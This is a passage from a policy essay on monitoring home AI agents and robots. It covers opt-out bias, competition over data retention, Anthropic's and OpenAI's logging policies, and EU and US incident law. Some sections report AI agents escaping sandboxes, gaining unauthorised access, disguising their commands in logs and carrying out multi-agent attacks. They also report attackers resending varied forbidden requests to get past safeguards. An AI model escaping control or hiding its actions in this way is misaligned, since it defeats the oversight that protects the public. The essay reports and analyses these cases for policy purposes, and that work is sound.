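Opt-outs distort comparisons over time less than they distort estimates of the rate itself. If an update halves the risk in every home and the same homes report before and after, the observed rate also halves, even though both figures are too low. The comparison becomes unreliable if the developer changes its consent screen at the same time, since a new group of people may start reporting.

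Lawenda's study measures a real case of such a bias. Many lists of websites come from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that is a major source of AI training data. Sites can block its crawler, and those that do are missing from the lists. Lawenda compared the Slovak list with a random sample of 10,000 domains from the country's complete registry and found that the list missed about a third of the sites that opted out of AI training, because they had blocked the crawler.

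Published figures on AI use have a similar gap. OpenAI describes a dataset, based on 1.8 million ChatGPT conversations, that excludes users who opted out of training, users who said they were under 18, and deleted chats. It can't show whether the excluded users use ChatGPT differently.

A robot developer could borrow Lawenda's method. The developer knows from its sales records roughly how many robots are in use, and could ask a random sample of owners who opted out whether they had had an accident. Many wouldn't answer, but the replies might at least show whether the telemetry was badly wrong.

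### Are the homes that opt out riskier?

No public study seems to compare accidents in homes that share an agent's data with accidents in homes that don't. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Zou found that people who gave AI assistants more sensitive tasks also used more privacy tools, even after accounting for their general concern about data. They were also willing to pay more to keep their conversations private. If users of home agents behave the same way, the homes that opt out will include many where the agent handles medical letters or bank accounts and a mistake could do the most damage. Anyone who wanted to use an agent to stalk a partner or commit fraud would also have an obvious reason to turn off reporting.

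On the other hand, people with more education used more privacy tools in Zou's survey, and older people used fewer. Owners who understand the settings may also set spending limits and check what the agent did. If older people are more likely to trip over a robot and less likely to opt out, the telemetry could make the robot look more dangerous than it is. But these patterns are weak, since all the factors in Zou's analysis together explained only 18% of the variation in how many tools people used.

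The direction of the bias may also depend on the default. If telemetry is off by default, the homes that report will tend to belong to enthusiasts, who try unusual tasks and may find strange faults sooner than other people. If it is on by default, the missing homes will mostly be those with strong views about privacy. A developer shouldn't assume that either group is typical, and would do better to publish a range of estimates than a single rate.

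### How to get more reports

Turning telemetry on by default is the easiest way to collect data from more homes. But many of those households will take part only because nobody noticed the setting, so their participation is weak evidence of consent. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a company sets on its users' behalf. One participant in the Go debate suggested requiring users to choose on or off, with no default. A robot could ask for this choice during setup. Judging by responses to Apple's prompt, a large minority might agree to telemetry, though the law may limit how a developer can ask.

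Sampling reduces what each home gives up, so people are less likely to refuse. It works well for measuring common faults but not for finding rare ones. If a fault affects one home in 100,000, a random sample of 16,000 has only about a 15% chance of including an affected home. A developer could sample routine data and still ask every home to report injuries.

Paying households addresses the free-rider problem most directly because it gives each one a private reason to contribute. In Zou's survey, people's choices between hypothetical plans implied that they would pay $2.97 a month to keep their conversations out of training and $11.20 to keep human reviewers from reading them. Compensating 100,000 homes at those rates would cost about $3.6 million or $13.4 million a year. The real cost could be higher, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. But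 the gap between the two prices suggests a developer could reduce opt-outs cheaply by promising that no employee will look at the data.

Some companies already offer services in exchange for data. Shift, a start-up, offered free cleaning in New York homes in return for first-person recordings of the work to train robots, according to *Startup offers free home cleaning–if it can record it all*. Payment creates its own selection bias, because it appeals most to people who need the money.

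Requiring a minimum report and leaving everything else optional would do more to correct the numbers. Suppose every robot had to report any injury and its own software version, but only willing homes sent the circumstances. In the example above, the developer would learn of all 18 incidents instead of 8 and could calculate the true rate. It would have details of only those 8, but they might be enough to find the cause if the same fault caused the others. The required minimum could grow with each update, so a developer could guard against this by publishing the exact list of fields and letting owners see each report before it leaves the house.

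A developer could also require monitoring only for risky abilities. A robot might fold laundry without reporting anything, but use the gas stove only if the owner allowed it to report stove faults. Every home where the robot used the stove would then send data on those faults, which removes the selection bias for that task. A family that preferred privacy could cook for itself, but the rule is harsher for a disabled person who bought the robot because she can't cook. The rule could also drive customers to a rival with fewer conditions.

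### Should privacy have a price?

Many people would object to several of these remedies on principle. If a family must pay more or accept a worse robot to keep its data, poorer households end up selling privacy that richer ones can afford to keep. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes users of AI assistants who reported that functions stopped working properly after they opted out, and who felt pressured to share their data as a result. Paying subscribers felt especially cheated. Børnich's sliding scale of privacy for NEO owners is open to the same complaint.

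The objection is strongest when the developer withholds a feature that doesn't depend on the data. A robot can fold towels equally well whether or not its maker receives video of the laundry room, so disabling towel folding for owners who refuse to share the video would only penalise them. The objection is weaker when the data makes a dangerous ability safer. If a robot operates a gas stove, a leak can kill neighbours who never chose the robot, so it seems fair to ask the owner to share reports of stove faults in return for using that ability. Even then, the developer should ask only for the data it needs to detect the danger, which would rarely include video.

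Payment also wouldn't reach everyone who gives up privacy. A discount of $11 a month would go to the account holder, but the nanny in the same recordings would get nothing.

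## Will competition push developers to drop monitoring?

A developer that lets its robot use a gas stove only if the owner shares reports of stove faults may lose customers to a rival with no such condition. More generally, many users prefer a company that records less about them, so a developer can attract customers by checking less of what its agents do or by deleting the records sooner. Its rivals then have to do the same or lose customers, and all of them may end up monitoring less than they would without competition.

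Suppose companies A and B each earn 10 while both monitor their agents. If A alone drops monitoring, it takes customers worth 2 from B but loses 1 to accidents that monitoring would have prevented, so A earns 11 and B earns 8. If both drop monitoring, neither gains customers and each loses 1 to accidents, so each earns 9. The table gives A's earnings first, then B's.

| | B monitors | B drops monitoring |
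|---|---|---|
| A monitors | 10, 10 | 8, 11 |
| A drops monitoring | 11, 8 | 9, 9 |

A earns more by dropping monitoring, whatever B does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if B monitors, and 9 instead of 8 if B doesn't. B faces the same choice. Both therefore drop monitoring and earn 9 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if accidents cost the company 3. If B keeps monitoring, A then earns 10 by keeping it too and 9 by dropping it. If B drops monitoring, A earns 8 by keeping it and 7 by dropping it. A earns more by keeping monitoring in both cases. A company gains from dropping it only if the customers it wins are worth more than the accidents it has to pay for.

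The accidents could do the same damage in both versions, say 3 per company. In the first version, households and their neighbours would bear 2 of that, so when both companies drop monitoring, each loses 1 and other people lose 4 in total. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who pays when an agent causes harm. It also depends on whether customers can tell how much a company monitors, because a company can't attract them with privacy they don't know about.

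### What happened when Anthropic required logs

A policy change at Anthropic tested this argument in 2026. Some of its business customers had zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not normally store their prompts or the models' outputs, though it kept the results of its automated safety checks. From June 9, customers who wanted its most capable models, then Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to let their prompts and the outputs be stored for 30 days.

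Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in limited cases, such as when automated systems had flagged something, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Ring had no similar controls when its employee was watching customers' bedrooms.

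Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. Its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), warned of real risks to the business, "especially if competitors do not follow". In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, OpenAI instead promised to keep zero data retention for eligible customers and pointed out that some other recent models required customers to give it up.

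Anthropic's data retention requirement had also led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their use of the models, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). On September 1, 12 weeks after the requirement took effect, Anthropic let eligible business customers use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with zero data retention while it finished a replacement system.

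So far this looks much like the example, except that neither company simply gave up monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, in which the customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of those records for serious misuse and stolen passwords, and send any alerts to the customer's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the conversations.

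OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, works similarly, except that OpenAI also learns the type and severity of each alert and can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. Monitoring across sessions therefore continued, and customers regained control of their data. Competition seems to have produced a better design than Anthropic's original.

However, it left some customers with inadequate safeguards for about 12 weeks, by Anthropic's own reasoning. In September, the company wrote that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it was "not sufficient" for models this capable. Its older safeguards for zero-retention customers worked in roughly that way, and the replacement reached a public beta only in late November. Pogorelec cites a real example of the danger, an operation against roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic reported in September.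 In it, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

Developers also learn less about faults from the new systems. If an agent misbehaves, the developer can't read the conversation behind the alert unless the customer chooses to share it. The alert alone may be enough to stop an attack, but an investigator would have to ask the customer for the log to find out why an agent bought forty bottles of detergent.

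The retreat was also incomplete. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fable 5.2 billiger, Claude Data kommt ungefragt*, reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still requires 30 days of retention unless Anthropic expressly allows an exception.

### Why households haven't had the same offer

Business customers had a lot of bargaining power. Anthropic designed its new system with more than 100 of them, and held discussions with a quarter of the 100 largest US companies and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses provide most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to go public.

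A family that dislikes the terms can only cancel its subscription. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans from zero retention, and OpenAI excludes its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. The June rule did not affect Anthropic's consumer users, because the company already stored their conversations.

The main consumer services keep data for quite different periods. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, as they stood in 2026.

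| Service | Ordinary conversations | A more private option | Data that may stay longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Incognito chats, which Anthropic doesn't use for training | Training data, up to 5 years if the user allows it; flagged chats, up to 2 years; their safety scores, up to 7 years |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats, which OpenAI may keep for 30 days for safety | Chats already separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons |
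| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | 72 hours with the "Keep Activity" setting off | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

Gemini's 72-hour option shows that a consumer service can keep data briefly and still do some safety work. Under this option, Google stops training its models on future chats unless the user sends feedback, but it can still use them to protect users and the public, with help from human reviewers. That separates training from safety more clearly than 1X's opt-out for NEO does. But 72 hours is too short to investigate a mistake that a family notices the following week.

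Some companies market their products on privacy. In 2024 Apple announced that many of its AI features would run on the user's device, and that its servers would not keep the requests sent to them. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in 2025 and advertised that it kept no logs. These offers haven't forced the largest services to match them, as the table shows. One likely reason is that, as Zou's survey found, many people don't know whether their assistant's developer trains on their conversations.

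Consumers may also want some monitoring, particularly of an agent that can spend their money. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, which have their own computers and work across the apps their users connect. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promotes a separate check before these agents act. If advertising such a check can attract customers, a developer that dropped it would lose business.

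Agents can also give a developer a reason to keep data longer. OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, in January 2025. The company said it might keep deleted chats and screenshots for up to 90 days to help combat misuse, according to *OpenAI's Operator May Store Deleted Data for Up to 90 Days*. The limit for deleted ChatGPT conversations was 30 days. Competition had evidently not pushed retention periods for agents below those for chatbots.

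Developers could adapt the new business systems for homes by letting a family store its agent's records on its own device while automated checks search them. But it is hard to decide who should get the alerts. A bank has security staff to receive them, but in a home they would normally go to the account holder, who might be using the agent to track a partner. Also sending the company each alert's type and severity, as OpenAI does, would help in that case, but the company would have to judge the alert without seeing the evidence.

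### Agents that report to nobody

A household can avoid the developer's monitoring entirely by running a downloaded model on its own computer. For example, Home Assistant, free software for controlling lights, locks and heating, can connect to such a model.

Nobody seems to publish a reliable count of how many households used private agents in late 2026. These agents leave little to count, and download figures are a poor substitute because an enthusiast may download ten models and use none of them, and a company may copy a single download onto a thousand machines. The number of households is probably small compared with the audience for ChatGPT or Gemini, because running a private agent takes a fairly powerful computer and somebody willing to maintain it.

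Some agents that appear to be local run only partly on the user's computer. Chan and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, a program that turns a language model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. A user could run AutoGPT at home with OpenAI's GPT-4, but OpenAI's servers would still receive whatever the model read. Counting installations of agent software would therefore overstate how many households avoid monitoring.

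Even a small number of local agents limits what a developer can achieve by monitoring its own agents. If its rules become too intrusive, a stalker has more reason to switch to a local model than a family that wants help with the shopping does. The developer would lose sight of some of the most dangerous users while still recording the rest. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large groups of agents that no operator runs, but this oversight wouldn't cover an agent on a family's own computer.

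Ordinary faults are less of a problem. Other companies often run the same downloadable models on their servers, where they can notice common mistakes. The developer can then publish a corrected version, though it can't make households install it. But faults that arise from one owner's combination of tools will mostly stay hidden.

### The pull of training data

Competition can also lead developers to collect more data from homes, because they need it to improve their agents. A summary that OpenAI published under EU law lists more than a million hours of publicly available video among the training data for GPT-6 Astra. Public videos rarely come with data on the matching robot movements, which robot developers need. This helps explain why 1X and Tau want recordings of chores in real homes.

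Consumer AI has moved in this direction before. When Anthropic began using consumers' conversations for training unless they opted out, it gave existing users until October 8, 2025 to choose a setting. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The company says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Businesses pay for this privacy through their contracts, while many consumers pay for the service and also contribute their data.

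A developer can profit from collecting recordings without profiting from searching them for danger. Suppose recordings from homes are worth 3 to its training programme and cost it 2 in lost customers, so it collects them. Paying staff to search them for dangerous faults would cost another 1 but prevent accidents that would cost the company only 0.5. The developer therefore does best by collecting everything and reviewing very little, while households lose privacy and get almost none of the safety that might have justified the loss.

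A less direct version of this problem occurs when engineers still review the recordings but look only for failures that affect sales. They will notice a robot that takes twenty minutes to fold a shirt, but they may count a task as completed even if the robot occasionally leaves a knife within a toddler's reach.

### The incentive not to know

Developers sometimes fail to examine records even when privacy is no obstacle. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its model evaluations on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A week later, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

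The transcripts contained at least one strong clue, a passage in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a critic's judgement, but the timing partly supports it. The timing also shows a useful effect of competition, since one company's disclosure seems to have prompted another to look.

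There is no evidence that Anthropic deliberately avoided looking. But a company can have good financial reasons not to look, because knowing about a problem often creates obligations. Carmakers with better telemetry have more crashes to report, and Ford's duty to report the two fatal BlueCruise crashes began only when it heard about them. Survivors of the Tumbler Ridge shooting are suing OpenAI partly because its system had flagged the attacker's account, an allegation they could not have made if the company had never checked.

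Suppose that finding a fault early would cost a developer 4 in repairs, reports and compensation. If the developer doesn't look, there is a one-in-four chance that somebody else will find the fault, which would cost the developer 12. Not looking would therefore cost 3 on average, which is less than the cost of finding the fault early. If courts treated the failure to look as negligence in itself, and the cost when somebody else finds the fault rose to 20, not looking would cost 5 on average and looking would be cheaper.

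Companies don't always follow this incentive. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about, but not to search for it. Many search anyway, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for human review even for customers with zero retention. However, this material is unusually easy to condemn, and a company that ignored it would risk a scandal. Few customers would be as angry at a developer for not searching for invoices its agent had misread.

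Systems that prevent the developer from seeing conversations could make deliberate ignorance easier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic built theirs in response to real privacy concerns, but another developer could adopt a similar system mainly to be able to say it didn't know. Outsiders could test this by asking what the automated checks look for and how often anyone acts on an alert. A developer that couldn't answer would probably not be using the system for safety.

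### Rules, liability and insurance

A legal minimum is the simplest way out of the prisoner's dilemma. If the law required both companies in the first example to monitor, neither could gain 2 by stopping, and each would earn 10. The minimum could be as narrow as the compulsory injury reports described earlier, which would leave developers free to compete on how little else they collected. The law couldn't cover a model that somebody had already downloaded, but it could cover a robot that used such a model, because a company still has to sell the robot.

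Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause would raise the company's share of accident costs from 1 towards 3, at which point monitoring would be worth its cost to the company even without a rule requiring it. The company could then choose the cheapest method that prevents accidents, which might involve local checks instead of recordings.

But liability depends on proof. If an agent sends a family's savings to the wrong account and the developer has kept no log, the family may be unable to show what went wrong. Stricter liability could even encourage developers to delete records sooner. Courts could counter this by assuming the agent was at fault when the developer has no reasonable record, or by accepting the household's own log as evidence.

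Liability also has less effect on a company that can't afford to pay for the damage it causes. For example, a start-up might have $5 million in assets and a 2% chance each year that its robots cause a fire that does $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose only its $5 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000. Monitoring that halves the chance of a fire and costs $300,000 a year would reduce the expected damage by $500,000 but save the start-up only $50,000, so the start-up won't buy it.

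Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer that had to cover the whole $50 million would save $500,000 a year on average if the start-up monitored its robots, so it could afford a discount of more than $300,000. The start-up would then have a reason to monitor before any accident happened. But an insurer needs to know how often robots start fires and how much monitoring helps. For a new product, much of that information would have to come from telemetry, so early premiums would partly be guesses. Insurers might also demand more data than safety requires, unless the law limited their requests.

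### Could developers simply agree?

Competitors could promise one another to keep monitoring. In the first example, A and B would both be better off if they kept the promise, but each would gain by secretly breaking it. An agreement would therefore need outside inspections or a penalty.

An agreement among developers to keep monitoring might also be illegal. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press covered the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had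 said that safety work didn't need to wait for an exemption.

The suit doesn't establish that an agreement existed, let alone that it was illegal. But customers could make a similar, perhaps stronger, complaint about an agreement on monitoring. Privacy is part of what they are buying, so if developers agreed to offer less of it, that could resemble agreeing to sell a worse product. The developers would have to show that the safety benefit justified the restriction, and even a successful defence could be expensive.

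When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted some antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026, most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That guidance might distinguish a common format for reporting accidents, which leaves companies free to compete, from an agreement that every company will store conversations for at least 30 days.

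Anthropic's experience supports that distinction. If the leading developers had all agreed in June to require 30 days of retention, business customers would have had no alternative, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to let them hold their own records. Developers that want a common minimum could instead ask lawmakers for one, since US courts generally allow competitors to lobby the government together. Legislation would be slower than a private agreement, but households would have a chance to object.

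## What does the law require, and what rules have been proposed?

As of December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States seems to require an ordinary home agent to send telemetry to its developer. Several laws require companies to report serious accidents they know about, and several others limit what companies can collect from a home. Lawmakers wrote most of these laws for other products, so it is often unclear how they apply to a robot that folds laundry or an agent that answers the family's email.

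### Is a home agent high-risk under European law?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main monitoring duties to systems it classifies as high-risk. A system can qualify if its developer intends it for a sensitive area listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. It can also qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the product laws in Annex I.

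Housework, shopping and personal email are not on the Annex III list, but some features could put a home agent on it. The list includes systems intended to recognise emotions, so it might cover a robot that its developer markets for detecting sadness in an older relative. It also includes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers, which might cover an agent marketed for checking on a nanny.

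A physical robot is more likely to qualify as a product, especially if machine learning controls how it avoids hurting people. Whether it does depends on which product-safety law covers the robot and how lawmakers have linked that law to the AI Act.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. They start on December 2, 2027 for systems in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, an unofficial copy of the text.

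### Logs, monitoring and incident reports

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help companies recognise risks and monitor the product after it is sold, according to RGPD's online copy of *Article 12*. However, a robot could meet this requirement with a log that never leaves the house.

A separate rule in the Act covers "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise (RGPD's *Article 26*). But Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that deployers' duties don't apply to people using AI for purely personal purposes, so a family can delete its robot's log whenever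 it likes.

The developer has a similar duty to keep logs for six months, but again only logs under its control. If the only log is on the robot, arguably nobody has to keep it.

The European Commission's *Article 72* comes closest to requiring telemetry. The developer of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, so the developer can't simply wait for complaints. But the data may come from deployers or "other sources", and the effort has to be proportionate to the risk. A developer could perhaps comply by combining test homes, volunteers and regular surveys of owners. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which may show how much data regulators expect.

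The European Commission's *Article 73* requires developers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or serious damage to property. A developer normally has 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

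The developer must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that might affect later findings about the cause. Companies that update their agents every few days would have to be careful. If a robot started a kitchen fire, the developer would want to fix the software in every other home immediately, but it should tell the regulator first and keep a copy of the faulty version.

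These articles apply to whole systems, but the Act also covers the models inside them. The European Commission (2025) draws this distinction in draft guidance on incident reporting, which mentions Article 55 separately. Since August 2025, that article has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. A company whose model runs a home agent could therefore have to report such incidents even if the agent itself isn't high-risk. The article doesn't specify how the company should learn of incidents in people's homes.

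Other European laws already apply to many home robots. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers of consumer products to report accidents that kill or seriously injure someone, without undue delay once they know of them. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report actively exploited security flaws, with a first warning due within 24 hours of becoming aware of them.

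From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require these products to record security-related activity, such as access to data, and to let users opt out of the recording. It won't require the products to send these records to their makers, and it will limit the products to the data they need for their purpose.

### European limits on taking data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to process only the personal data it needs for a specified purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. The law's exemption for purely household activity covers only the people in the household, so a developer that receives their data has to comply.

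A developer also needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is one, but a company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the interests of the people whose data it processes. Preventing injuries is a strong interest, and a count of grip errors intrudes very little, so a developer could probably justify collecting it. It would have much more trouble justifying video of every chore. Raw content will often reveal information about a person's health, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for processing health data.

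The ePrivacy Directive separately requires companies, in general, to get a user's consent before reading information stored on the user's device, even if that information isn't personal. It makes an exception for access that is strictly necessary to provide an online service the user has requested. European regulators have applied the rule to connected devices as well as phones and computers. They have generally read the exception narrowly, so product analytics don't qualify just because the company finds them useful.

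The Data Act gives owners rights over what a connected product records. Since September 2025, users have been able to request data from their devices free of charge and have it sent to another company, such as a repairer. The maker may use non-personal data from the device, even a fault code, only under a contract with the user.

The Data Act's right of access covers readings but not the conclusions a company derives from them. A family could use it to request its robot's grip-force data, but would need the GDPR's right of access to see a risk score the developer had given the family. If an owner requests data about someone else in the home, such as a nanny, the company needs a valid basis under the GDPR before handing it over.

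### When the developer must monitor but can't collect

Suppose that in late 2028, 100,000 European homes have a robot that counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The developer has to collect data on the robot's performance, so it asks each household for permission to read error reports, and 60,000 refuse. The duty to monitor doesn't by itself allow the developer to read the reports from those homes, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive in force.

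The developer could argue that some reports are strictly necessary for the service, since a family that asks a robot for help in the kitchen presumably wants it to work safely. This argument is plausible for a signal that the robot has injured someone, but weak for statistics on how long it takes to load a dishwasher. A cautious developer would use data from the 40,000 willing homes and survey the rest. That might satisfy Article 72, but it would bring back selection bias.

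Guidance from the Commission can't override the consent rule, so a compulsory safety signal would be much less open to legal challenge if legislation authorised it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving much of the rule into the GDPR and adding exceptions, including one for keeping a service or device secure. Lawmakers could add a similar exception for a short, published list of safety events.

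An agent that runs on a company's servers can't work unless the family's data reaches the company, so the conflict is instead about what the company does with the data afterwards. A six-month log would help an investigator trace the misunderstood remark about a child's allergy. It would also record the family's life in detail, which is hard to reconcile with data minimisation if nothing has gone wrong. Data protection law overrides the six-month rule for deployers, so an operator might have to delete parts of a log early.

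### American privacy and product law

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did with Ring and General Motors, but much of this enforcement holds companies to their own promises. It doesn't set a standard for how much telemetry a developer should collect.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires an online service to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows the user is under 13. The FTC's updated rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, also forbid keeping this information indefinitely.

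A general household robot may not be aimed at children, but its telemetry could easily show the developer that the robot is talking to a six-year-old. The developer would then have legal duties that it could have avoided by not looking at the data. Florida is suing OpenAI and seeks an order to change how the company collects data from children under 13, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

Some states restrict collection more directly. Maryland's privacy law generally limits companies to the personal data reasonably necessary to provide or maintain a product the customer has requested. Finding dangerous faults could count as maintaining a robot, but training the next model on the same recordings probably wouldn't. In June 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, led a coalition against a federal bill that he said would weaken state privacy protections, according to his office's *Consumer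 Protection* page. If Congress replaced state privacy laws with a weaker national standard, developers could collect more data without any new duty to use it for safety.

Physical robots also come under the Consumer Product Safety Act. A manufacturer must notify the federal product-safety regulator within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. The regulator's rules treat a company as knowing what a reasonable company in its position would have known. A robot maker that ignored thousands of burn-related fault codes could therefore be violating the Act even if no executive had read them. This comes closer than most reporting laws to requiring companies to review their data, but it doesn't require them to collect it. The Act probably doesn't cover an agent that exists only as software.

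### Incident laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

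The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning roughly that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
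- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

Few accidents at home would qualify. A developer might have to report a loss of control if a robot running on its frontier model ignored repeated commands to stop and broke someone's arm. The same injury probably wouldn't count if the robot had mistaken a sleeve for a towel. An agent that sent a family's savings to the wrong account wouldn't count either. A small model running on a robot's own chip would probably fall below the computing threshold.

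Even the Hugging Face break-in may not have met the definition. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said OpenAI didn't have to report it, because the law covers only death, injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law also covers deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking. METR later found that some agents had disguised their commands in the records. It's debatable whether this materially increased catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't exclude the incident as clearly as KQED implied.

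The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories but sets a shorter deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The final version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

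Neither law requires developers to collect data from users, but both require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical incidents. A company that committed in its framework to monitoring its home agents would have to do so, but it could commit to less monitoring instead.

California and New York let members of the public report incidents, but exempt developers' incident reports from public-records laws. California will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. A family would therefore have trouble finding out whether a developer had reported an accident like its own.

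### California's suit against OpenAI

California has also tried to use older laws to punish poor monitoring. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

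According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If so, it shows how hard it is for outsiders to investigate a developer that holds nearly all the evidence.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the suit appears to single it out. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards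 in its research systems.

The suit concerns agents in testing, but its reasoning could extend to agents used in homes. A developer that advertised constant safety monitoring and then ignored the alerts might face a similar deception claim. Because a developer that promised nothing would be safer from such a claim, a victory on this ground alone could lead companies to say less about monitoring.

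The nuisance claim could matter more because it doesn't depend on a promise. If the court accepted that inadequate monitoring can endanger the public, developers would have a reason to monitor regardless of what they had advertised. But a public nuisance has to affect a considerable number of people, so the claim might cover thousands of home agents attacking strangers' computers but probably not a robot that injured its owner.

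### What starts each duty

| Law | What the company must do | What starts the duty | Does it cover home agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Collect and analyse performance data | Selling a high-risk system, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Only if high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Becoming aware | Only if high-risk |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Report deaths and serious injuries without undue delay | Knowing of the accident | Robots, but software is less clear |
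| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Report dangerous defects within 24 hours | Having information that a reasonable company would recognise as a warning | Robots, but probably not software alone |
| SB 53 | Report critical incidents within 15 days | Discovering the incident | Only frontier models and extreme cases |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Report critical incidents within 72 hours | Determining or reasonably believing that one occurred | Only frontier models and extreme cases |

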